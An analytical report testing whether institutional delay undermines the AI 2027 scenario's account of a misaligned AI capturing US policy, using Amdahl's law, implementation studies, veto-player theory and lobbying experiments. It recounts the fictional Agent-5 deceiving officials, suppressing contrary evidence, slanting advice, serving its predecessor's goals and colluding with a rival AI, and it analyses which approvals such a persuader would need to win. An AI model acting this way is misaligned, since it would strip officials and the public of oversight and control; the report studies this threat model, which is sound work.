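# Institutional delay that persuasion cannot remove, and what it means for AI 2027's account of political capture

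## AI 2027's account of political capture and the objection from delay

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, published online in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 into the 2030s. In December 2027, the company's AI becomes superintelligent (much better than the best human at every cognitive task). Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Lifland is a forecaster with a strong competitive record, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing computer science degrees at Harvard. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The group also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play through such a future, and on comments from more than 100 people.

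AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a less capable but more transparent design and eventually builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company and government leaders. In the "race" ending, the company continues with Agent-4, and humanity loses control and then dies. AI 2027 recommends neither ending. The race ending was written first, based on what seemed most plausible, and the slowdown ending was added to show how things might go better from the same starting point.

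AI 2027 describes political capture in its race ending. In October 2027 a leaked memo about Agent-4 causes a public outcry, and a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November. It gives the committee evidence that it can be trusted, prevents contrary evidence from appearing, and wins permission to do more, including lobbying the government for the company. By December powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders consult it directly, most of them for hours a day, and it has begun to slant its advice and broker favours. During 2028 it convinces the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, takes on a larger role in the armed forces, and directs the building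 of factories and robots in special economic zones where the government has waived most regulation. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart arrange a treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor, which shares their aims rather than either country's.

The scenario involves no coup. Officials keep their formal powers but use them as an outside party wishes, which this report calls policy capture. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland put the point of no return in late 2027, so on his view the most important part of the capture takes about three months from the committee's vote. The scenario also assumes that one company is far ahead, which Lifland now thinks less likely than a close race. A later variant from his organisation, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.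 Lifland guessed that the government would still come to trust one supplier above the others, but he was not sure.

Since publication, the forecasts behind AI 2027 have moved later and then most of the way back. Its forecasters originally thought 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when the scenario came out and later moved to 2030. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5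 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, roughly an AI that a leading company would give up its whole human research staff to keep. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate.

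These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states that they assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They do not cover how long an AI would need to win over a government once it exists. A critic who doubts AI 2027's account of political capture therefore has to argue about politics, and can no longer count on the AI arriving late.

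### What the authors claim about persuasion

*AI 2027* depicts political capture through ordinary office politics and lobbying, done extremely well. Its note on "superpersuasion" leaves open whether even a superintelligence could get a typical person to betray their country just by typing to them, and nothing of the kind happens in the scenario. Agent-5 does have some advantages over any human lobbyist, since its advice is better than anyone else's and comes sooner. Many officials already believe the AI is trustworthy, so it only has to reinforce that belief. They are also busy worrying about voters, jobs, the opposition party and China. *AI 2027* adds that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist.

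That claim is more modest about Agent-5's skill than about how quickly it succeeds. Corporate lobbyists do get their way, but it often takes years, and they have to wait for hearings and budget cycles like everyone else. If Agent-5 were no better than they are, something other than persuasion would have to explain why three months are enough. AI 2027 offers three possible explanations: officials are impatient because they fear losing to China, Agent-5 is useful enough that they want more of it anyway, and a committee of ten and a president make the early decisions.

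Some people who know the scenario well think it understates how persuasive AI could be. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a facilitator of the tabletop exercises argues that most participants underestimate how persuasive such systems would be, and gives the example of an AI that tries to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is working against them. AI systems have already out-persuaded human experts on policy questions and charitable giving, in experiments with 6,923 people that Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 462*. It therefore seems fair to grant the story a superhuman persuader, as the objection from delay also does. A superhuman persuader is an AI that is better than any human at changing what people believe and decide, considered apart from its ability to do other work.

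### The objection

The argument runs as follows.

1. Much of the time between a proposal and its taking effect goes on steps that law, procedure or the physical world requires, such as votes, waiting periods, drafting and construction.
2. Persuasion changes what people believe and decide. It does not carry out a required step.
3. Persuasion therefore shortens only part of the route, and a superhuman persuader has to wait for the rest like anyone else.

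The argument counts against *AI 2027* only if Agent-5's route to control depends on enough steps whose delays persuasion cannot remove. A plan that requires a new statute certainly does. But when OpenBrain's leaders advise the President against a pause treaty with China, he nods, and no further step is needed. *AI 2027* also includes institutional delay. In its account of 2026, the Department of Defense is slow to adopt OpenBrain's models because of bureaucracy and procurement, and in 2028 new medicines still seem to move very slowly through the Food and Drug Administration. The disagreement is over how much delay there is and whether it would obstruct Agent-5.

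Versions of the objection appeared as soon as the scenario did. In April 2025, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) published a critique whose writer liked the chapters on 2025 and 2026 but doubted what followed. The writer argued that an AI able to do everything better than the best humans does not automatically do it in the world, and that once intelligence is no longer scarce, something else becomes the bottleneck. The critique lists eight kinds of friction, including oblivious officials, street protests, robot manufacturing and paperwork, and its writer doubts that lobbying could remove them all.

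The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi made a broader case in May 2026 against a genre of writing in which artificial general intelligence dissolves institutions and leaves a government that does exactly what the person at the top wants. They argue that officials spend much of their effort weighing aims that have no common measure, while writers in this genre picture a bureaucracy as a device for passing orders down, whose only fault is that it garbles them. Farrell and Shalizi borrow an example from Herbert Simon, a founder of both AI and the study of administration. The Work Projects Administration, an American public employment agency of the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and getting help to the unemployed immediately. More computing power does not settle such a choice, because it is political, and officials at every level work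 it out by adjusting to each other.

Farrell and Shalizi only partly support the objection, because they are writing about AI that replaces officials, not AI that persuades them. Part of their case also assumes that language models and their near successors have limited abilities, so it weakens as the models improve. Their point about incommensurable aims is less affected. But if a trade-off drags on because officials disagree, a superhuman persuader would be well suited to ending the disagreement. Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, puts more emphasis on the work of carrying out decisions, where agreement helps less.

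### Four kinds of stage

The first premise lumps together delays that have little in common. It helps to sort them by what brings each one to an end:

- An **agreement-bound stage** lasts until certain people consent. Two siblings who inherit a house together cannot normally sell it until both sign.
- A **work-bound stage** lasts until someone finishes the drafting, analysis, coding or similar work. A tax return waits for somebody to go through the receipts.
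- A **date-bound stage** lasts until a period fixed by law or rule has run, or a fixed date arrives. In Texas a couple with a new marriage licence must normally wait 72 hours before the ceremony.
- A **construction-bound stage** lasts until someone has built, delivered or connected physical things. A family cannot properly live in a new house before it has water and electricity.

Persuasion directly shortens only agreement-bound stages. It can win over the reluctant sibling, but it cannot add up the receipts. Agent-5 can also do the work itself. In AI 2027, 400,000 copies of it run at once, and officials find it as good as the best employee anyone has ever had, at a hundred times the speed. It would finish the tax return in minutes. Agent-5 could therefore greatly shorten work-bound stages, even though its persuasion would barely affect them, so showing that persuasion cannot shorten a stage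 does not show that Agent-5 cannot. The opposite mistake is to credit Agent-5's persuasiveness with time that its clerical work saved.

Neither talent shortens a 72-hour wait, but a waiver can. A waiver is a lawful decision by a named official or body to shorten or skip a required step. A Texas judge, for example, can waive the wait for a marriage. Where somebody holds such a power, a date-bound stage becomes in effect an agreement-bound one with a single person to convince. The objection's second premise is weakest in these cases and strongest where nobody holds the power, as with the end of a US president's term, which the Constitution fixes.

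Construction falls somewhere in between. Persuasion can move a project to the front of the queue and a good worker can improve the design, but the concrete still needs time to set. AI 2027 accepts delay of this kind. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why an AI that is superintelligent by December 2027 waits until 2030 to take over. Lifland answered that it wants to be very sure it can survive without people, which means building factories, power plants and robots first. He added that he and his co-authors had no strong view on exactly how long the wait would be.

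### What is left once everyone agrees

In political science, a veto point is a stage at which a person or body can stop a decision from going ahead, and a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. Because the person holding up a decision at a veto point might be persuaded, a critic of *AI 2027* cannot simply count the veto points in American government and treat each one as a fixed obstacle. A bill that spends eight months in a committee may have needed only a few days of the committee's time. The rest of the delay may have come from a chair who disliked the bill or saw no reason to hurry, and lobbyists are hired to win over such chairs.

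Persuasion could remove most of the frictions that The Algorithmic Bridge lists, because they come from people who are unconvinced: the official who would shut the project down, the official who notices nothing, the protesters, and the investor who wants to see returns first. If all of them changed their minds, the main remaining frictions would be manufacturing robots, retraining people set in their routines, and paperwork, which an AI can do.

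The time a procedure has usually taken is poor evidence for the objection, because it includes both the time the steps needed and the time people held out. A better test is to suppose that everyone whose consent the law requires gives it on the first day, and then ask how long the process would still take. This includes officials who can grant waivers, so a waiting period that one of them can lift doesn't count as delay. The test should leave out the AI's own labour, which needs a separate estimate. AI 2027 does not claim that any AI could produce such unanimity, so the test assumes more successful persuasion than the scenario does. Any delay that remains would hold up any persuader, however strong, unless the persuader first got the law changed, which also means going through required steps.

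How much of a delay persuasion can remove varies greatly from case to case. Suppose the two siblings and their buyer all agree on the first day. The sale must still wait perhaps six weeks for a title search and the lender's checks. Persuasion has removed nearly all of the delay if the siblings would otherwise have quarrelled for two years, but almost none if they were never going to quarrel.

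## How much time persuasion can save in a process with many steps

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, is the standard formula for how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up. In computing, extra processors speed up only the work that several processors can do at once, and the rest takes as long as before. The law applies equally well to a process made up of committee meetings and waiting periods, as long as the stages follow one another.

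### Amdahl's law

Suppose a process originally takes 1 unit of time. Let p be the share of that time that goes on the stages someone manages to speed up, and let s be the factor by which those stages get faster. They now take p/s instead of p, while the other stages still take 1 − p. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, if half of a process gets five times faster, p is 0.5 and s is 5. The new total time is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of the original, so the process runs about 1.7 times as fast.

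As s grows, p/s approaches zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75% of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times as fast.

For persuasion, p is the share of the process's time spent waiting for people to consent, and s is how many times faster the persuader gets that consent. A persuader who wins everyone over instantly makes the process 10 times as fast if waiting for consent took up 90% of the time, twice as fast if it took up half, and only 1.1 times as fast if it took up 10%. These are upper limits, and they depend only on p, not on the persuader's skill.

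Amdahl (1967) made the original argument in words and a single figure, without an equation. He estimated that "housekeeping", the work of managing data, accounted for 40% of the instructions executed in production runs, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Because housekeeping seemed to be sequential, he doubted that extra processors would speed it up. But he also noted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. Similarly, in government, a waiting period limits the speed-up only until somebody finds a lawful way around it.

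*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to scientific research and argues that even an extremely powerful AI would mainly relieve some of the bottlenecks. The slow parts it lists include collecting samples from the ocean floor, building laboratories and telescopes, and certifying that aircraft are safe. Certification involves both analysis that an AI could do and tests that it could not speed up. Anyone who applies the formula to government has to separate these two kinds of work first, or p will be wrong.

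### An invented 400-day process

In an invented example with round numbers, a government decision takes 400 days from proposal to effect. Waiting for people to agree takes 120 days, drafting and analysis take 160, and fixed legal periods take the other 120. Each stage starts when the previous one ends.

| What changes | Agreement | Work | Fixed periods | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
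| Nothing | 120 | 160 | 120 | 400 | 1 |
| Everyone agrees at once | 0 | 160 | 120 | 280 | 1.4 |
| The work also goes ten times faster | 0 | 16 | 120 | 136 | 2.9 |
| Someone also waives the fixed periods | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 25 |

A perfect persuader would save 120 days. A very good human lobbyist who got agreement four times faster than usual would save 90 days, and the process would take 310. A superhuman persuader could save at most 30 more. If real processes are anything like this one, Agent-5's exact persuasiveness matters fairly little to *AI 2027*'s account, and its ability to do the drafting and analysis matters more.

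The last column of the table can mislead, because each speed-up depends on the order of the changes. The waiver saves 120 days, the same as instant agreement and fewer than the 144 days that faster work saves. It raises the speed-up from 2.9 to 25 because it comes last, when little else is left. If the waiver came second, before the AI did any work, the process would take 160 days and the speed-up would be 2.5.

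Whoever can waive the fixed periods still matters most, but now because those periods make up 120 of the 136 days that remain after people have agreed and AI has made the work ten times faster. If AI made the work a hundred times faster instead, the total would fall only to about 122 days. If nobody can waive the periods, the process takes at least 120 days, however capable the AI is.

In *AI 2027*, the most important part of the capture takes about 90 days. The invented process would fit easily into that time, but only with the waiver. A single fixed period of more than 90 days would break the scenario's timetable if Agent-5's route had to pass through it and nobody could waive it. If the route contains no such period, the formula gives no reason to doubt the timetable.

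The shares in a real process are harder to establish than the table suggests. *AI's most important number has never been measured* describes running into this problem while trying to calculate how much AI could speed up office work. The essay starts from a study that followed 57 American physicians for 430 hours and found that they spent 27% of the day face to face with patients. If that 27% could not shrink, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to about 3.7 times. But the researchers had recorded how the doctors spent their time without asking how much of the contact was necessary. The essay concludes that such figures describe habits and withdraws the argument built on them. The measured durations of real rulemakings have the same weakness.

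The essay also distinguishes laws that require someone's approval from laws that require time to pass. A radiologist must sign each report, but signing takes seconds, so if an AI reads the scans, the radiologist can get through far more reports without any change in the law. Many government rules likewise require a particular official's approval, which can be very quick. These rules prevent an AI from replacing the official, but they add little delay once the official is willing. If a rule requires 60 days to pass, the official's willingness does not shorten the wait.

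### Steps that run at the same time

Adding up the lengths of the stages gives the total time only if each stage has to wait for the one before it. In many processes the stages overlap, and the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, which project managers call the critical path. Shortening a step off this path does not make the whole process shorter.

Suppose that in the invented process officials negotiate while their staff draft. The 120 days of negotiation then fall within the 160 days of drafting, so the process takes 280 days, and instant agreement would not shorten it. If the negotiation ran alongside the fixed periods instead, the total would still be 280 days. Neither persuasion nor a waiver of the fixed periods would reduce it alone, but both together would save 120 days.

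Several agencies often review a proposal at the same time, so the review lasts as long as the slowest agency takes. If five agencies take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 120 days, persuading the four fastest to answer immediately saves no time. Persuading the slowest to do so saves 80 days, because the review must still wait for the agency that takes 40. A persuader therefore has to find the slowest agency, and winning it over may save less time than that agency's full delay.

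Overlap can also help the persuader. If everyone in the 400-day process agreed to start all three parts on the first day, it would finish in 160 days without any part getting shorter. Officials who trust a project often allow this, for example by letting staff prepare contracts before the final approval. But some steps depend on others. The public cannot comment on a draft until it is written, and some waiting periods begin only at publication.

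In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that Amdahl's law holds the size of the problem fixed. On larger problems the sequential part can become negligible, and large numbers of processors are then very efficient. The political equivalent would be an AI that pursues hundreds of proposals at once, which Agent-5 would have enough copies to do. Each proposal would still take 280 days, but many more would finish in a year. This would help an AI that could use any of a hundred different concessions, but not one whose plan needs a particular approval by a particular date.

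### Oakland and the odds of getting through

Amdahl's law gives the duration of a process that finishes, but many never do because somebody refuses. Persuasion affects a proposal's chance of getting through very differently than it affects how long the proposal takes.

The best-known study of the first question, *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973), follows a jobs programme run by the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, in Oakland, California. In 1966 the EDA had $23 million for public works there and announced that they would produce 3,000 jobs. In the largest part of the plan, the Port of Oakland, a local public body, was to build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to an airline, World Airways. In return the airline would hire long-term unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities. The port did not award contracts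 for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971. By then the programme had created perhaps 100 jobs, few of which had gone to the people it was meant for.

Nobody had set out to stop the EDA's project in Oakland. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) recounts that Congress had provided the money, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of approvals the project needed. They counted 30 decision points, which together required 70 separate agreements, and asked how likely it was that all 70 would be reached.

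If each agreement has the same chance of success and none affects any other, the chance of getting all of them is the single chance multiplied by itself 70 times:

- With an 80% chance each time, it is 0.8⁷⁰, or about 0.00000016. That is roughly one in six million.
- With a 95% chance each time, it is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 0.03.
- With a 99% chance each time, it is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49.

A persuader who raised the chance of each agreement from 80% to 99% would increase the whole project's chance of success from almost zero to about half. To bring it to 90%, the persuader would need to raise the chance of each agreement to about 99.85%.

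Persuasion may not shorten the wait at all. Suppose each agreement takes a week to process after the official says yes (another invented figure), and the 70 agreements are processed one after another. A project that gets all of them takes 70 weeks, whether its chance of getting them was one in six million or one in two. So a superhuman persuader could nearly always get its way in the end and still have to wait more than a year.

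Oakland supports the objection from delay less than it may seem to, because much of the delay there came from disagreement. The worker training plan needed approval from the airline, the EDA, the state's employment department and units of two federal departments. Reviews and negotiations lasted nearly two years, until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the plan in 1968. That same year, the port asked the EDA to cover a cost overrun of nearly $5 million on the hangar. The EDA used the request to press for hiring commitments and refused it in early 1969, and no construction took place in the meantime. A superhuman persuader might have settled both disputes in days, but it would still have had to wait for the hangar to go up and for the workers to learn their trade.

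The case also shows that consent can lapse. Early in 1969 the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. O'Toole quotes the book's causes of failure, including that "Agreements had to be maintained after they were reached." Delay therefore lowers a project's odds of success. If each month of waiting carried a 2% chance that some necessary supporter would drop out, a project would have about a one in six chance of failing during a nine-month wait, even after everyone had agreed. Agent-5 would be better placed than most lobbyists to keep supporters from dropping out, because officials consult it so often.

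### Replies to the multiplication

Federal programmes do get carried out, which is hard to explain if we multiply together the chances of each agreement. Either the chance of each agreement is usually far above 80%, or the agreements are not independent, or people can recover from a refusal.

Elinor Bowen argued in 1982 that a wider use of probability theory makes success look much more likely. People who want a programme to succeed can ask again after a refusal, put several clearances into one package, build a bandwagon so that each agreement makes the next more likely, or cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals. Some simple sums show how much difference this makes, starting from an 80% chance at each of the 70 clearances:

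- **Persistence.** If the sponsor may ask three times at each clearance, with a fresh 80% chance each time, the chance of getting that clearance rises to 99.2%. The chance of getting all 70 rises to about 57%.
- **Packaging.** If the sponsor combines the 70 clearances into 10 packages, and each package is as likely to pass as a single clearance was, the overall chance is about 11%.
- **Bandwagons.** If the first 10 officials decide independently and the other 60 always follow them, the chance is again about 11%.

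None of these tactics requires superhuman skill, and lobbyists use all of them. Patient people can therefore already get part of the advantage that the multiplication seems to give a superhuman persuader.

The tactics also affect how long a process takes, so odds and duration are less separate than the earlier sums implied. Packaging can shorten a process by reducing the number of steps, while persistence lengthens it. Suppose that every request takes a week and the sponsor may keep asking until the answer is yes. Success is then certain eventually, and the 70 clearances take 87.5 weeks on average if each request has an 80% chance of approval, or just under 71 weeks if it has a 99% chance. The better persuader saves about 17 weeks but does not improve the final odds. It gains much more where a refusal is final, as the veto of the Oakland training plan was.

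Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and questioned the whole model. He found that its result depends on its assumptions and method of calculation, that its probabilities have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. This seems right, and it rules out using 0.8 or 0.99 to estimate what any real lobbyist, human or artificial, would achieve. The arithmetic still shows that a small change at each step can make a very large difference over many independent steps, but one would have to examine a given government process to find out whether it has them.

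Alexander also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other. If 70 officials each have an 80% chance of agreeing and decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about one in six million. If they all follow the same superior, it is 80%, because only the superior's decision matters. Most governments are somewhere in between, and a persuader who knew who follows whom could concentrate on a few people.

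The officials in *AI 2027* are less independent of one another than usual because many of them take advice from the same AI, Agent-5. While they trust it, Agent-5 can bring dozens of people to the same view within days. But one discovery could also turn many of them against it at once, and the longer a proposal waits, the more likely somebody is to make that discovery.

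## Legislatures, where many people must agree and floor time is short

Passing a statute usually requires more people's consent than any other way of changing policy. In the United States, a bill normally needs a majority of the 435 members of the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators and the President's signature. A superhuman persuader would need to win over only the people whose support decides whether the bill passes, but it would then have to wait for the bill to go through legislative procedure.

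### Veto players on a line

To work out whose consent matters, Tsebelis (2000) asks in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* which alternatives every veto player would prefer to the current policy. He calls this set the winset. If it is empty, policy stays as it is.

Suppose the law makes companies test each new AI model for 60 days before releasing it. The House, the Senate and the President each have an ideal number of days, and each prefers whichever option is closer to that ideal. In this invented example, the positions are:

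| Veto player | Ideal number of days | Would prefer to the current 60 |
|---|---|---|
| House | 20 | 0 to 59 |
| Senate | 40 | 21 to 59 |
| President | 50 | 41 to 59 |

Only the options from 41 to 59 days suit all three, so those make up the winset. Adding a fourth veto player cannot enlarge it, because an option that the President would veto still fails, whatever the newcomer thinks. The effect depends on where the newcomer stands:

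- With an ideal of 30 days, the newcomer accepts everything the other three accept, and nothing changes. Tsebelis describes a player who stands between two others in this way as "absorbed".
- With an ideal of 55 days, the newcomer accepts only 51 to 59, so the winset shrinks to that range.
- With an ideal of 70 days, the newcomer wants longer tests, which the others reject. The winset is empty, and the 60-day rule stays.

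Suppose a persuader wants to cut the tests to 10 days. Converting only the House does not change the winset, because the House was not the obstacle. Converting only the President widens the winset to 21 to 59 days, and the Senate becomes the obstacle. The persuader gets 10 days only by converting the Senate as well. If a fourth player wants 70 days, converting the other three achieves nothing. As with several agencies reviewing a proposal at once, success depends on finding which player is the obstacle.

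The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the House can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will choose 41 days, the acceptable option closest to its own ideal. A persuader who wanted 55 days would only have to win over the House, since the Senate and the President already prefer 55 to 60. Tsebelis argues that in the American system Congress holds this advantage over the President, who can accept or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it.

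Because a chamber has many members, its voting rule affects what it will accept. If the Senate could pass the bill by simple majority, the senator in the middle would decide. Because it usually takes 60 votes to end debate, the bill also needs a senator closer to the current policy. If that senator's ideal is 55 days, the winset shrinks from 41–59 to 51–59. The political scientist David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties held the White House and Congress as when one party held both. Tsebelis explains this puzzling finding with the 60-vote rule, which meant that most important bills needed votes from both parties anyway.

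The theory shows which changes are possible and whom a persuader would have to move. How long the change would take depends on procedure.

### A bill's path from committee to signature

The table follows an ordinary bill that starts in the House. It leaves out drafting, which can take months but is work an AI could do.

| Stage | Who must agree | Fixed waits | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
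| House committee | The chair, who schedules the bill, and a majority of the committee | About three working days' notice before the committee amends and votes on the bill, and two more if members want to add written views to its report | The chair and the senior minority member together, or a committee majority, can shorten the notice; the House can bypass the committee |
| House floor | The majority leadership and a majority of members | 72 hours for members to read the text | A majority of the House, or two-thirds under a faster procedure |
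| Senate committee | The chair and a majority of the committee | Short notice and reporting periods | The full Senate, by unanimous consent |
| Senate floor | The majority leader, 60 senators to end debate, then a simple majority | A day between asking for a vote to end debate and holding it, then up to 30 more hours of debate | The full Senate, by unanimous consent |
| Agreement on one text | Both chambers, if the Senate has changed the House's bill | Further waits if senators object again | As above |
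| President | The President, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto | None; the President may take up to ten days, not counting Sundays | The President, by signing at once |

Floor action in the Senate takes longest when any senator objects. A contested bill may need cloture, the procedure for ending debate, both on the motion to take up the bill and on the bill itself. Suppose 16 senators sign the first cloture petition on a Monday. The Senate votes on it on Wednesday, and if 60 senators agree, opponents can still use up to 30 hours, until Thursday evening. Supporters then file the second petition. The Senate votes on that petition on Saturday, and another 30 hours push the final vote to Sunday. If senators go home for the weekend, the bill runs into the following week.

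With unanimous consent, the same bill can pass the Senate in minutes. The majority leader asks to skip the remaining steps, and the Senate skips them if nobody objects. This removes the day before each cloture vote, the 30 hours and the time for reading reports. The agreement does not bind the House or the President. A single senator can also block it by objecting, which can delay the bill by about a week even if the other 99 agree.

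Congress could pass a finished draft and the President could sign it the same day if everyone whose consent the law requires agreed. The Constitution sets no minimum time, and members can set aside every rule that imposes a fixed wait. These stages therefore depend on agreement rather than on fixed dates, although some need a great many people to agree. This weakens the argument from delay, at least where it relies on fixed periods. A critic of *AI 2027* could argue more strongly from the number of people who must be persuaded and the shortage of floor time.

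### Floor time

In a two-year Congress, members introduce more than 10,000 bills and usually enact a few hundred. If each contested bill takes about a week of the Senate's time, the Senate can handle at most a few dozen a year, and budgets and nominations take up some of that time too. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

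A persuader can get its bill moved to the front of this queue, but then some other bill has to wait. Agent-5's ability to pursue hundreds of proposals at once would also help it less here than in agencies, because every contested proposal has to pass through the same chamber. It could seek unanimous consent for each proposal, or do what lobbyists do and attach its proposals to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. One vote would then cover the whole package, though opponents would have a chance to strip proposals out.

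### Why a persuaded legislator may still vote no

A legislator who believes a bill is good policy may still have reasons to vote against it. Voters may dislike it. Party leaders, who influence committee seats and decide which bills get floor time, may have promised to defeat it. A donor may threaten to pay for a rival's campaign. These risks are often real, and a persuader cannot remove them by correcting a mistaken belief.

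An adviser as good as Agent-5 could work around some of these obstacles. It could suggest an amendment that satisfies the donor, write the speech that explains the vote at home, or arrange a favour in return. It could also persuade the party leader, who might bring over dozens of members who would never have read the briefing. But each of these routes means persuading someone else or making another trade. Voters also far outnumber senators, and winning them over is a separate task whose timing depends partly on election dates.

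Some evidence suggests that pressure from constituents influences legislators more than a lobbyist's call does. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) cites an experiment by Alan Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. Calls from constituents seemed to be more effective. Camp and colleagues also point out that party leaders, the press, the public and lobbyists cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote, so legislators have to ignore most of these appeals most of the time.

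### What lobbying does in practice

Camp and colleagues ran four field experiments between 2016 and 2018 in one southern and one northern state legislature. In each, a lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators information about real bills or budget items, and the researchers counted how many then publicly supported the measures.

In the South, the lobbyist was a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans' causes. He briefed legislators in person, and the researchers measured support by whether legislators cosponsored a bill. In the North, a college's lobbyist and later the president of a trade association sent emails about education funding, and the researchers counted supportive tweets. The last column of the table gives the estimated effect in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets.

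| Experiment | Legislators | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South, March 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| North, May 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| North, January 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| North, March 2018 | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of the effects differs significantly from zero. Repeating the information did not help either. Northern legislators who received it in both 2016 and 2017 supported the items 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who received it in neither year.

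These results do not rule out small effects. The data from the southern experiment are consistent with a true gain of nearly 3 percentage points. Tweets are also a crude measure, since a legislator can help with a budget item without mentioning it in public. The lobbyists also came late, when the text of the bills was mostly settled. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, by helping to draft a bill or by winning over the few people who decide whether it advances.

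In the southern legislature, a legislative staffer gave the same information to another randomly chosen group. Support in that group was 26.7%, about ten points higher than in the group that nobody briefed. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. But by chance the staffer had received more than his share of two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1), which is not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with the same staffer did find an effect, of about 5 points.

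If persuasion depends on trust in the source, Agent-5 is more like the staffer than the lobbyists. *AI 2027* describes officials who consult the AI all day and already believe it is on their side. An outside lobbyist with one page of facts has neither that access nor that trust. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that Agent-5 would fail, though they count against the idea that a typical lobbyist could change many votes just by supplying good information.

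Lobbying looks more effective at an earlier stage. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, studied Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organised interests must report which bills they lobby on and what position they take. This let them look beyond the famous bills that reach a final vote. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda, and it predicted outcomes especially well when it opposed a bill. It did not win committee members' votes.

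The study does not prove that lobbying caused these outcomes, since groups may choose to oppose bills that are already in trouble. But the pattern makes sense, because a chair or majority leader can keep a bill off the agenda without anyone else's agreement, while passing one takes a majority. A persuader who wanted to stop legislation would have far fewer people to win over, and the same advantage exists well beyond legislatures.

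Even well-organised campaigns for change often fail. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists in Washington were working. On about 60% of them, policy had not changed after four years. Some proposals lost because the other side had more support, and others never got floor time. A superhuman persuader with no equally capable rival could overcome much of the opposition, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often such an AI would fail. It does show that it would be unusual for an ordinary lobbyist to get a major law through in three months.

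### Five statutes and attempted statutes

Legislatures sometimes move much faster than that. The table sets three quick laws beside two slower efforts.

| Measure | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British steel act | Introduced on 12 April 2025 | Law on 12 April 2025 | Same day |
| US bank rescue | Treasury's draft of 20 September 2008 | Law on 3 October 2008 | 13 days |
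| USA PATRIOT Act | Administration's draft of 19 September 2001 | Law on 26 October 2001 | 37 days |
| EU delay of AI rules | Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 | In force on 27 July 2026 | 250 days |
| US bar on state AI laws | House vote of 22 May 2025 | No statute by late November 2026 | More than 550 days so far |

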